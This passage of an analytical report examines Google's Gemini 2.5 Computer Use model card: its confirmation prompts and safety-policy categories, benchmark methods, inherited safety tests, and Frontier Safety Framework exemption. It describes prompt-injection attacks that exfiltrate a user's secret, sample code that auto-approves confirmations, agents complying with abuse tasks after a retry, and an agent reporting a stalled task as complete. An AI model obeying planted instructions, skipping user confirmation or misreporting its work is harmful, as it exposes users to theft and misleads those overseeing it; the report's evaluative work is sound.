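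The card has no evidence on whether people read the prompts. Google's sample code shows the same red warning and yes-or-no question for a cookie banner as for a payment, which gives people little reason to read them. Someone who has said yes to nine banners could easily approve a payment next without noticing. Developers can make this less likely by displaying payments differently, with the amount and the recipient in large type. They can also reduce the number of prompts, for example by letting the agent choose "reject all" on cookie banners, but that choice might itself trigger a confirmation request, which the developer would have to honour.

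### The policy categories of 2026

On 24 June 2026, Google launched "configurable safety policies" with the Computer Use tool for Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes* (2026), a copy of Google's notes. The late October version of Google's manual, whose sample code names Gemini 3.8 Flash, lists seven categories that help the safety service determine whether to require user confirmation.

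| Category | What it covers | Nearest example in the 2025 card |
|---|---|---|
| `FINANCIAL_TRANSACTIONS` | Payments, retail checkout, regulated goods | Financial and retail payments |
| `SENSITIVE_DATA_MODIFICATION` | Changes to health, financial or government records | Accessing health or financial records |
| `COMMUNICATION_TOOL` | Sending emails, chat messages or drafts | Sending communications |
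| `ACCOUNT_CREATION` | Registering new accounts on websites | None |
| `DATA_MODIFICATION` | Changes to the file system, data sharing, deletion | Modifying or managing files |
| `USER_CONSENT_MANAGEMENT` | Cookie banners and privacy prompts | None |
| `LEGAL_TERMS_AND_AGREEMENTS` | Accepting terms of service or contracts | None |

These seven categories are clearer than anything Google published about the 2.5 model's service, and three of them go beyond the card's examples. Google now requires "user takeover" for cookie banners, which implies that the user does the clicking. The protection for records may have narrowed, because the card asked for confirmation before the agent opened a health or financial record, while the new category covers only changes to one. None of the seven covers CAPTCHAs, although the sample system instruction still does, in the same contradictory words.

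Developers can switch off some of these policies with the `disabled_safety_policies` setting, but Google doesn't list which ones. In its example, a user wants to archive old log files, and the developer disables `DATA_MODIFICATION` so that the agent can proceed. The setting is rather coarse, because the same category also covers deletion and data sharing, which the user didn't ask for.

A day after the launch, Google renamed the setting from `safety_policy_overrides` and added a note that overrides aren't guaranteed to bypass `require_confirmation`, according to Tech Dev Notes' change log. Developers therefore still have to write the code that prompts the user. But a developer who finds the prompts annoying can now switch off a category through Google's own setting, which presumably doesn't break Google's terms as skipping a prompt in client code does.

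In its June announcement, Google described explicit user confirmation for sensitive or irreversible actions as one of two "optional" safeguards for businesses. That seems inconsistent with the manual, where the categories are built in and the developer has to turn them off. Google may have meant only that businesses can opt out.

Google also shortened its sample code, and the new version is less safe to copy. The 2025 sample waited for the user to answer. The late October 2026 version prints the explanation, returns "CONTINUE" without waiting, and marks the action as acknowledged. A comment lists "TERMINATE" as the alternative. The code also never checks which verdict it received, so it would treat a "blocked" verdict in the same field as an approved action. The sample is presumably a placeholder for developers to complete, but if a developer pasted it in unchanged, the agent would make purchases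 without waiting for the user's approval.

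## The performance results and how they were obtained

In the card's results table, Google DeepMind compares the new model with two of Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which powers the browser agent Operator. The scores date from October 2025 or earlier. The table below adds a column showing who ran each test, which the card's labels don't always make clear.

| Benchmark | Label in the card | Who ran the test | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's agent |
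|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | Official leaderboard | Google for Gemini, the benchmark's authors for Operator | 69.0% | — | — | 61.3% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Measured by Browserbase | Browserbase | 65.7% | 55.0% | 61.0% | 44.3% |
| WebVoyager | Official leaderboard | Google for Gemini, OpenAI for its own agent | 88.9% | — | — | 87.0% |
| WebVoyager | Measured by Browserbase | Browserbase | 79.9% | 71.4% | 69.4% | 61.0% |
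| AndroidWorld | Measured by Google DeepMind | Google | 69.7% | 56.0% | 62.1% | No access to the model |
| OSWorld | Self-reported | Each model's developer | Desktop control not supported | 61.4% | 42.2% | 38.1% |

The Gemini model leads in every row where it has a score, but the size of the lead depends heavily on who ran the test. On WebVoyager it beats OpenAI's agent by 1.9 points in one row and by 18.9 in the next.

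### What each benchmark asks

Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) grades them by the number of steps a person needed: 83 are easy (five or fewer), 143 medium and 74 hard (eleven or more). One task, reproduced in a dataset on Hugging Face, is to find the GameStop shop closest to a given postcode, look up its opening hours and set it as the home store.

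*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is older and easier. It has 643 tasks on 15 well-known sites, most of them written by a language model from a smaller set of examples. A typical task is to find the price of a two-year protection plan for a PS4 on Amazon. To test how hard such tasks were, Xue and colleagues built a crude agent that ran one Google search and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks and 22% of a sample from their own benchmark, so a score near 90% on WebVoyager is less impressive than it sounds.

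AndroidWorld tests the model on an emulated phone, with 116 tasks in 20 apps, such as creating a calendar event or sending a text message. A program checks the phone's internal state afterwards, so the test needs no human raters. Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) report in *AndroidWorld* that people completed 80% of the tasks. The Gemini model scored about ten points lower. The benchmark is Google's own, and Google's evaluation note credits Rawles and three of his co-authors.

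OSWorld tests models on 369 desktop computer tasks. Google DeepMind kept the OSWorld row in its results table although its Gemini model has no score there, so readers can see what rival models could do and the Gemini model couldn't. One weakness of the test is that each task always starts from the same state. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recorded a leading model's successful clicks and had a small script repeat them without looking at the screen. The script scored 71.1%, against 70.6% for the model.

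### How Google ran and judged its tests

According to Google's evaluation note, the team ran the web tests in browsers hosted by Anchor and used its own published sample agent with the default settings. For Online-Mind2Web, it switched off two of the model's standard actions, `search` and `navigate`, and deleted the sentences about them from the system instruction. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, which runs the leaderboard, requires agents to start from the specified site because an agent that starts at Google Search may solve the task on a different, easier site.

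Google gave the model one attempt at each task. Some developers instead report whether any of several attempts succeeded, a measure that comes from code-writing tests, where a failed program leaves the problem unchanged. D'Oro and colleagues object that an agent's attempt changes the application it works in. If an agent orders the wrong kettle and then orders the right one on a second try, the user ends up with both. Google's single-attempt score is the better measure of what a user would experience.

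Three people then judged each run separately. Google DeepMind asked them to examine the goal, the agent's steps and its final answer, and to decide whether it had followed all the instructions and completed the task correctly. The majority judgment determined the result, so a run that one rater considered a failure could count the same as a unanimous success. Google DeepMind doesn't report how often the raters disagreed. For Online-Mind2Web, the benchmark's organisers also validated the results independently.

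Careerflow, which reproduces the leaderboard, reports that the model completed 77.1% of easy tasks, 71.3% of medium tasks and 55.4% of hard tasks. That is 64, 102 and 41 tasks respectively, for a total of 207 successes and 93 failures.

Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a third-party compilation, lists a lower score of 57.3% for the same model under WebJudge, the language-model judge that Xue and colleagues designed for the benchmark. They found that the recommended version of WebJudge agreed with people about 86% of the time and scored all six of the agents they tested lower than people did. But the largest gap among those six was nine points, and the gap between 57.3% and 69.0% is nearly twelve. Some of the 69.0% may reflect lenient raters, although the organisers' validation is evidence against this.

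Google changed the WebVoyager test because many of its tasks referred to past dates or to products no longer on sale. It moved the dates into the future and dropped 84 tasks that were still impossible, leaving 559. Google DeepMind calls this industry practice and describes the resulting score of 88.9% as self-reported, but the card labels it "Official Leaderboard". "Self-reported" is the safer description because the note mentions validation by a benchmark's organisers only for Online-Mind2Web.

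It is also unclear whether the model could use Google Search on WebVoyager. Google DeepMind writes that the settings followed "the same process" as for Online-Mind2Web, which may or may not mean that the same two actions were excluded. This matters because a single search solves about half of WebVoyager's tasks.

On AndroidWorld, Google excluded eight browser actions for its own model, added three phone actions, such as a long press, and wrote a new system prompt. It gave the Claude models a similar prompt, a list of tools to avoid and four added actions. Both developers' models worked from screenshots alone. This looks like a fair attempt at a comparison, but Google adapted a competitor's tool to its own benchmark, and Anthropic might have done it differently. AndroidWorld has only 116 tasks, so Gemini's 7.6-point lead over Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

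### Why Browserbase's scores are lower

Browserbase measured the Gemini model 3.3 points lower than Google on Online-Mind2Web and 9.0 points lower on WebVoyager.

The smaller gap is ten tasks out of 300 and could easily be chance. A single run over 300 tasks with a success rate near 69% has a margin of error of about five points. That assumes the tasks are independent, and D'Oro and colleagues show that the uncertainty is larger when tasks involve similar pages and skills.

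The nine-point gap is too large to be chance alone, and the most likely cause is the choice of tasks. Browserbase's *Training & evaluating browser agents* criticises "quietly pruning benchmarks" and announces that the company has published all 3,772 of its human-checked evaluations. Running four models on 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks and 643 WebVoyager tasks gives exactly that number, so Browserbase seems to have kept the full WebVoyager set, although it doesn't say how it handled outdated tasks. If Google had also kept the 84 tasks it discarded and counted each as a failure, its score would have been about 77%, slightly below Browserbase's 79.9%.

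Google DeepMind regards Browserbase's figures as the better basis for comparing models. Developers run WebVoyager at different times and leave out different tasks, so their self-reported scores are hard to compare. Browserbase tested every model on the same questions and websites on the same day.

The set-up can matter as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 61.0% on Online-Mind2Web in Browserbase's runs, but between 36.7% and 40.0% in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which connected it to the browser through different software. The browser platform can also do part of the task. A VentureBeat reporter saw the Gemini model appear to solve a CAPTCHA in Browserbase's demo, but Willison found that Browserbase's own software had done the solving in that demo.

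Identical test conditions can still favor some models over others. Browserbase stopped each agent after 50 steps on Online-Mind2Web and 75 on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues had found that Operator explores a lot, often taking more than 100 screenshots in a run. A 50-step limit would cut many of those runs short, which may be one reason OpenAI's agent scored 61.3% in their test and 44.3% in Browserbase's.

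Browserbase also had a stake in the result. Its post describes a partnership in which its infrastructure helped to train the Gemini model as well as evaluate it. The published data makes the scores easier to check than most, but Google DeepMind's description of the platform as "third-party" overstates its independence.

### The latency chart

In the launch post, Google DeepMind also claims the lowest latency, meaning the shortest time to finish a task. A chart plots speed against accuracy on Browserbase's Online-Mind2Web runs, and its text description lists "70%+ accuracy" at about 225 seconds for the model. The model card's table lists 65.7% for the same benchmark, also run by Browserbase.

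Browserbase's post doesn't resolve the discrepancy, because its text gives no accuracy figures. It mentions more than 200 experiment runs, so the chart and the table may show different runs. Alternatively, whoever wrote the chart's description may have misread the axis. Steel.dev lists 65.0% from Browserbase's public leaderboard for the model inside Stagehand, Browserbase's agent framework. That is much closer to the table's 65.7% than to 70%, so 65.7% is the figure to use.

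A later ranking on the Stagehand site, updated in June 2026, lists the model at 42.86% and 161 seconds. Most of the ranking's scores are multiples of 1/42, which suggests a much smaller set of tasks, so the drop from 65.7% is probably weak evidence about the model.

Early users also reported figures, which VentureBeat repeated. Google's payments team said the model recovered over 60% of failed test runs, and Autotab, an agent company, reported gains of up to 18% on its hardest evaluations. Neither figure comes with a description of the test.

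The October 2025 scores are now far below the best. Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, a collection of official rankings kept by a company with its own web agent, lists a top score of 97.7% on Online-Mind2Web by August 2026. The top score on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of OSWorld, was 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*. The leader on OSWorld 2.0 completed only 20.6% of its 108 long workflows.

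### What the scores say about safety

Accuracy has some bearing on safety, since one of the card's risk categories is a model that misreads a page and presses the wrong button. A model that completes more tasks presumably does this less often. But the raters recorded only whether each task succeeded, so the 93 failures on Online-Mind2Web could include both an agent that gave up on a page that wouldn't load and one that sent a form with the wrong details.

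Xue and colleagues found that Operator applied the wrong filter or sorting option, or none, in 57.7% of its failures and made navigation errors in 19.6%. Most of these errors would only give the user poor search results. Google DeepMind published no such breakdown for the Gemini model, and Operator's errors are weak evidence of how another company's agent fails.

A run marked as successful can also include harmful steps. According to the AndroidWorld paper's summary of its checks, the program that grades a text-message task looks for the right message to the right number, so an agent that first sent the message to a stranger and then to the right person would apparently pass. On web tasks, human raters who looked at every step might notice a similar mistake, but Google's question to them doesn't mention side effects. The raters also had to rely on the steps rather than the agent's own account,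 which can be wrong. In VentureBeat's trial, the model stalled while shopping for garden lights but still reported that it had completed the task.

The benchmarks also leave out many of the situations where a mistake would do the most harm. Rawles and colleagues chose apps that don't need a login, and He and colleagues excluded websites that require one, so an agent in these tests has no access to a user's real bank account or mailbox. The benchmarks contain no planted hostile instructions, so a high score doesn't show whether an agent can resist prompt injection.

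### Confirmation requests during the tests

Some of the tasks should have triggered the safety service's requests for confirmation. Sending a text message is an AndroidWorld task, and the card lists sending communications among the actions that need a person's approval. Live websites often show cookie banners, which Google gives as an example of something to confirm. Google DeepMind doesn't explain in the card or the evaluation note what happened when a request came up.

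The simplest way to handle requests for approval during testing would be a script that always answered yes. The scores would then show how the model performs for a user who approves everything. Automatic approval is reasonable in a test, but Google's terms forbid developers to use it in their products. Google might instead have counted each request as the end of the run, in which case the scores understate the model's skill. Or it might have switched the service off, in which case the tested system differed slightly from the one developers received. It is also possible that the service rarely requested approval.

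The Android system prompt doesn't help decide between these. It tells the model to complete the task exactly as stated and save any changes, with no instruction to check with the user first. Any request for approval would probably have come from the safety service, not the model.

The latency figure has the same gap. If a script approved the actions, the 225 seconds exclude the time a real user would take to read and answer each request.

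Google's own runs covered 975 tasks across the three benchmarks. If the team had saved the API's responses, it could have counted the confirmation requests without further testing. Developers would then know whether to expect one request in twenty tasks or several in each. Outside researchers may be able to count the requests in Browserbase's runs, if the traces Browserbase published include the `safety_decision` field.

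## Safety testing carried over from Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google ran new tests of how well the Computer Use model completes tasks. For safety, Google DeepMind writes in the card that "we rely on Ethics & Safety evaluations reported for Gemini 2.5 Pro", the model it is based on. A developer who wants a safety figure therefore has to look in the base model's documents and judge how well tests of a chatbot apply to a model that operates a computer.

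### Four activities and a missing table

The card lists four kinds of safety work:

- **Development evaluations.** Automated tests and human ratings, which ran throughout training and afterwards, tracked the model's progress.
- **Human red teaming.** Specialist teams deliberately tried to make the model misbehave.
- **Assurance evaluations.** People outside the development team tested the model to inform decisions about responsibility and safety.
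- **Ethics and safety reviews.** These took place before the release.

It isn't clear whether Google did this work on the Computer Use model or on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The card presents the list as an addition to the inherited evaluations, which suggests new work. But much of the wording, including the description of human red teaming, also appears in Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (May 2025), which covers preview versions of the base model. Google may well have tested the new model in all four ways, but the list is weak evidence that it did.

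The May card's list also includes automated red teaming, in which programs attack the model on a large scale. The Computer Use card leaves this out, although it introduces its list as incomplete. The May card also names the Responsibility and Safety Council, an internal body that reviewed the assurance results and decided on releases. The Computer Use card mentions only "reviews" and doesn't identify who held them or who could have stopped the launch.

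The older card also helps explain why the results are missing from the newer one. In the May card, a sentence about results "listed below" introduces a table of five automated tests. In the October card, nearly the same sentence comes before the three categories of risk, with no table and a typo ("based onoff of"). Google probably adapted the older text and dropped the table, which would be an editing slip and would also mean that nobody had prepared new figures to replace it.

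### The late arrival of the base model's card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported on 9 April that critics saw this as a breach of public promises. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on each major release more powerful than the existing state of the art, including its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

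A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the reporters that the company had run development and assurance evaluations before the release and that the documents were "forthcoming". The spokesperson didn't answer their questions about whether government testers in Britain or the United States had examined the model.

The six-page card appeared about a week after that article. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). He objected to the lack of detail about red teaming and suspected that Google either hadn't finished its tests or was holding back the results until the model reached all its users. Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It promised a fuller technical report when the model family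 left preview, and said it would publish such a report "once per model family".

Bankston saw a gap in that policy that might let Google stop publishing separate results for versions it had trained further for a particular job, such as coding, even though these can behave very differently from their base model. The gap affected Gemini 2.5 Computer Use six months later, because Google had already published the family's technical report, which doesn't cover previews.

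The technical report answered part of the April criticism by adding attack success rates for prompt injection, violation rates from automated red teaming and an account of how staff checked the answers that the automated tests had flagged. The May card's safety table has none of these. The report also gave results for severe risks and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of Google's Critical Capability Levels.

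### The content-safety results

The inherited automated content tests measure how often the model breaks Google's rules on harmful content and how well it follows instructions while staying within those rules. Google reports each result as a change from Gemini 1.5 Pro. A minus sign in the first three rows of the table means fewer violations, and a plus sign in the last row means an improvement.

| Automated test | March 2025 preview | May 2025 preview | Technical report |
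|---|---|---|---|
| Violations, text | −7.0% | −8.6% | −0.9% |
| Violations, several languages | −2.14% | −1.87% | −3.5% |
| Violations, image input | −0.8% | −2.8% | +1.8% |
| Instruction following | +4.3% | +10.9% | +14.8% |

The last column is closest to the June 2025 version that Google used to make the Computer Use model. Google updated its tests before the technical report and warns against comparing the figures with those in earlier cards, so the fall from 8.6 to 0.9 doesn't show that the model got worse.

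The image row is the closest to computer use, because a screenshot is an image, and it is the only row where the final model did worse than its predecessor. Google's staff examined the flagged answers and found that nearly all were false alarms or minor. Most of the real violations followed explicit requests for sexually suggestive or hateful material, usually for fiction. That is fairly reassuring about a chatbot. Google doesn't give the underlying rates, however, so a rise of 1.8 points could be from 1% to 2.8% or from 20% to 21.8%.

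Google also trained the 2.5 models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The May card lists the model's two main safety limitations as over-refusal and a tone that can sound "preachy". Reducing refusals makes sense for a chatbot, where a needless refusal annoys people and a borderline answer usually does little damage. The balance may be different for an agent, because a needless refusal leaves the user to fill in a form, while wrongly complying may send money or a message that nobody can recall.

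The May card lists six kinds of harmful content: child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit material and medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus. All six concern what a model writes or shows, so they don't cover actions such as opening forty accounts to collect a welcome discount on each.

The technical report's red-teaming figures also cover only what the model writes. Google instructed Gemini models to act as attackers and try to draw out answers that broke the rules on dangerous content. The violation rate was 24.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which shows progress between generations. The rates are high because the attackers learn from their failures, so they don't represent ordinary use.

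### The prompt-injection test

The prompt injection test carried over from Gemini 2.5 Pro uses an email scenario. The model can call functions to summarise a user's latest emails and send new ones, and its conversation with the user contains a secret, an invented passport number. An attacker emails the user, and the user asks the model for a summary. The attack succeeds if the model sends the passport number to the attacker.

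Google used three automated methods to produce the hostile emails, then tested the best email from each method on 500 held-out conversations. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro below are calculated from the changes Google reports.

| Attack method | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 98.2% | 61.4% | 40.8% |
| Beam Search | 99.4% | 63.8% | 4.2% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | 87.8% | 30.8% | 53.6% |

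Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted all three methods better than its predecessor, which Google credits to adversarial training. Two of the methods still obtained the passport number in more than 300 of the 500 conversations. In a May 2025 post, Google DeepMind (2025) called Gemini 2.5 "our most secure model family to date", which is consistent with these figures because the earlier models were even easier to attack. The rates are close to a worst case, since Google refined each attack at length and reported only the most successful version. A hostile email written once and sent to thousands of people would succeed much less often.

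The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than Pro against two of the three methods. Google concludes that Pro's greater capability still limits its defences. Google built the Computer Use model on Pro, presumably because controlling a browser takes a capable model.

None of these tests used a browser. In the injection test, the hostile text reached the model through a function that retrieves email. The image test used pictures, but Google doesn't describe them as screenshots. That test measured whether the answers broke content rules, so a model could pass it and still follow instructions written in a picture.

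Two months after the card came out, Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, called indirect prompt injection the "primary new threat facing all agentic browsers" in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*. Parker lists malicious sites, third-party material embedded in other pages, and user reviews as places where it can appear. The email test has some bearing on these because a stranger wrote the text in each case. But the Computer Use model takes in web pages by a different route from the one Google tested.

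### The case for and against inheriting the tests

Google DeepMind's only stated reason for relying on the older evaluations is that the new model derives from the one it tested. This is a good reason for some risks. The two models share an architecture and training data, and training a model to click buttons is unlikely to teach it anything about making a poison, so a test of what the base model knows should stay roughly valid.

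Repeating every test would also take a lot of work. Assurance evaluations need people from outside the development team, and Google has to keep updating its test questions as risks change. Google did add protections for computer use, namely training on high-stakes actions and a safety service.

The reasoning is weaker for refusals, because models learn to refuse in training, and further training can weaken that behaviour. The effects of training can be large. Injection attacks had success rates 36 to 57 points lower against Gemini 2.5 Pro than against its predecessor, largely because Google had trained it to resist them. Months of training for a different purpose, such as finishing web tasks, could push those rates back up without anyone noticing. An agent trained to complete forms might also learn to continue when it should stop.

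The change of setting raises two more doubts. First, the content tests grade only answers, but an agent also takes actions. Second, an agent reads screenshots, where an attacker's text can appear as part of an image.

Google could have rerun some of the safety tests on the Computer Use model and printed the results in a short table. When it updated the preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it reran the automated safety tests, the child-safety assessment and some of the cybersecurity tests. The two previews were only six weeks apart, yet instruction following had improved by 4.3% in one and 10.9% in the other. The most direct check would have been to send the same harmful requests and hostile pages to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Computer Use model. Google had both, but its documents contain no such comparison.

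### Evidence from other agents

*SEAM* (2026), a November 2026 study, provides the newest evidence about specialised models. It tests tasks in which the user's instruction is harmless and the agent can detect the harm only by reading the screen. The open-weight and flagship models carried out the harm in 70.9% to 91.6% of cases when they acted without a reasoning step, and in 17.5% to 51.9% when they reasoned first.

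The researchers then added one sentence about the hazard to the user's instruction and left the pages unchanged. Every general model improved, causing the harm in between 1.1% and 22.0% of cases. Two agents built for computer use hardly improved and still caused it in 71.6% and 50.7% of cases. This would be expected if training for computer use weakened a model's attention to safety, but it isn't proof, because the specialised agents may have started from weaker base models. They are also open-weight models, which anyone can download, while Google's is not.

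Refusal rates differ widely among computer-use models. *Fara-7B* (2025), a report on a small computer-use model of that name, gives results for two sets of harmful tasks. On the first, Fara-7B refused 94.2%, an OpenAI computer-use model 84.6%, and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, another agent, 3.8%. On the second, the rates were 81.9%, 69.3% and 5.4%. Fara-7B's developers ran the comparison, so its lead over the OpenAI model deserves some doubt, but the gap between the OpenAI model and UI-TARS is too wide to explain that way. Because models trained to control a browser can refuse most harmful tasks or hardly any, only testing a particular model will show how often it refuses.

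A model's safety can also vary with the setting without any retraining. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, attacked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with injections in a browser, and all 140 attempts on multi-step tasks failed. In a coding tool, with the hostile text placed in files that the agent loads for guidance, the most successful method worked on Sonnet 4.6 in 40 of 40 attempts and on GPT-5.4 in 79 of 100. Saban attributes the difference to developers concentrating their safety training on the browser.

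Saban wrote the browser attacks by hand and warns that optimised ones could do better. In a small trial, an automated attacker also failed in all 100 attempts, but it had only five tries at each combination of task and attack. The study does clearly show that a good result in one setting is a poor guide to another. For Gemini, the inference goes the other way, from email to the browser, and Google's email result wasn't good to begin with.

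Saban also found that the model still resisted browser attacks when the system prompt contained no safety guidance, and concluded that the resistance lies in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This partly supports Google's argument because a derived model starts with its base model's weights, but post-training then changes them.

Results can differ even among attacks that reach a model through pictures. In a smaller experiment, Saban found that the newest models attempted what the attacker wanted in 1 of 30 trials with pop-up windows and in 5 of 20 trials with hostile text in the page's own content. The samples are small, but the results suggest that testing one kind of screenshot isn't enough to show that a model is safe with the others.

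### Answering and acting

*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) gave misuse tasks to agents that operate phones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later general model, refused 4.4% of them at the first step and 14% at some point when it ran the whole task on a device. GPT-5.4's refusal rate rose from 37.9% to 76%. Some agents evidently recognise a harmful task only partway through, so a test that ends after one reply would underestimate how often they refuse.

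Refusal rates also varied with the kind of harm. At the first step, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 7.2% of the tasks involving harassment and abuse but 1.4% of those involving online fraud. Harassment is openly unpleasant, while fraud tends to consist of ordinary steps, such as registering an account or filling in a form. Google's content tests are closer to the harassment tasks, so a low violation rate for hate speech and harassment is little evidence of whether an agent will take part in a scam.

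Agents also need to be scored differently. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) instructs judges to focus on what the agent typed or pasted and whether it pressed Enter or Submit. If an agent sent a customer's details to the wrong company and then wrote the user a polite, accurate-sounding summary, a content test that graded only the summary would pass the agent.

*OS-Harm* tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models, including o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as agents on a benchmark of 150 desktop tasks covering deliberate misuse, prompt injection and model misbehaviour. All of them tended to comply directly with many of the misuse requests, so the base model's refusals were already unreliable on a desktop before Google trained it further for the browser.

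### Gemini 2.5 Pro with screenshots

The largest test of injection through screenshots came from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies supported it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and the organisers hid the models' names from them. An attack generally counted only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

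Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 8.5% of about 19,600 attempts, the highest rate of any model tested. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%. At least one attack on Gemini worked in each of the 37 scenarios that counted.

The rate was 16.2% when the agent worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard and 8.9% when it called software tools. The tool-use setting resembles Google's email test. If the difference holds up, it is direct evidence that a tool-use result understates the risk of computer use for this base model. However, the paper also describes tool use as the most vulnerable setting for every model except Claude Opus 4.5, which is inconsistent with these figures. It also tested only eight computer-use scenarios, on simple web pages built for the competition.

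The headline rate understates how often the model obeyed. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the planted action in about 16% of all attempts, and in roughly half of those it also met the test for the final answer. A harmful action hurts the user whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards.

These figures aren't comparable with Google's 61.4%, because Google replayed its best attack, while the competition counted every attempt, including poor ones. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. The paper's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but none from Google. Hiding the models' names should have prevented participants from favouring any company.

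The 16.2% may belong to the Computer Use model. The paper names only Gemini 2.5 Pro, but describes its computer-use agents as running through the AI companies' own APIs. Until late January 2026, Google's Computer Use tool worked only with the specialised model. If the competition took place before then, as its list of models suggests, the organisers may have used that model for these scenarios. They may equally have built their own mouse and keyboard functions for the general model.

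The organisers later replayed 2,679 successful attacks, and 45% of them worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the worst by this measure, since two other models were above 50%.

### Independent tests of the model itself

The only published safety test that clearly names the model appears to be hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025). In October 2025, the month the model launched, the company tested five browser agents on 20 common types of online abuse, such as running multiple accounts and impersonating a customer to support staff. It counted 16 cases for "Gemini Computer Use", excluding those that didn't apply.

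| Outcome for Gemini Computer Use | Cases |
|---|---|
| Completed the task | 14 of 16 |
| Refused | 0 |
| Lacked a feature the task needed | 3 |
| Needed one retry after an initial refusal | 5 |

The categories add up to more than 16 because they overlap. The model had no lasting refusals, but it apparently refused at first in five cases and complied when the testers asked again. Gemini's result was poor but not unusual for the time, since two other agents, from Anthropic and Manus, completed all 18 of their tasks without retries.

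hCaptcha has a commercial interest in the finding. It sells software that detects bots, and the report ends by recommending that software. Wolffarth (2025), in *Browser Agents Are Racing Ahead. Their Safety Isn't*, who manages hCaptcha's enterprise business, repeated the results in an opinion article a month later. The evidence in the report consists of a table of counts and short excerpts from testers' notes, and it doesn't identify the exact model version. Sixteen cases are also few. Even with no lasting refusals among them, the true refusal rate for such tasks could be as high as about one in five.

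The report doesn't mention confirmation requests either. Some of the tasks involved payment details, which should have triggered one, but a tester playing the abuser would have approved it. The result does cast doubt on whether the model reliably refuses harmful requests, and for that Google's card relies entirely on the base model's record.

Google has since built computer use into its general models, so developers who use those no longer have to ask whether one model's tests apply to another. But Saban's study used the same models in the browser and in the coding tool, changing only the setting. If Google tested Gemini 3.5 Flash only as a chatbot, the model's safety in a browser would still be untested.

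## Why the card claims exemption from the Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind uses its Frontier Safety Framework to check whether its most capable models could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a major cyber attack. It reports no such check for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. It explains the omission in the last paragraph of the card, in a single sentence that calls the model "not in scope for a Frontier Safety Framework assessment".

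The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers can use the model only through the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use tool.
2. The model's capabilities therefore extend only to controlling browsers and mobile interfaces.
3. The framework doesn't require an assessment of a model with such narrow capabilities.
4. So Google doesn't need to assess this one.

Google DeepMind does not state the third step, but the conclusion depends on it. The card's paragraph links to version 3.0 of the framework, so readers can check it.

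### What version 3.0 covers

Google DeepMind published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 22 September 2025, fifteen days before the card. It followed versions from May 2024 and February 2025. The announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), describes the changes as more risk domains and a refined assessment process. The new domain was harmful manipulation.

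The framework's central idea is the Critical Capability Level, a threshold at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. To set a level, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause that harm, then defines the level as the smallest set of capabilities the model would need to do so.

| Risk domain | Critical Capability Levels in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
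| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN) | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Cyber attacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with harm at the same scale |
| AI research | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; or can fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
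| Misalignment (illustrative) | Reasons well enough about its situation, and stealthily enough, that Google can't rule out its undermining human control; a higher level applies if this holds even under monitoring |

A payment to the wrong person is far below this scale. Even a full assessment would therefore have given developers little information about prompt injection or missed confirmations. The exemption leaves open whether training Gemini 2.5 Pro to operate a browser brought it closer to these levels.

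### Which models Google has to assess

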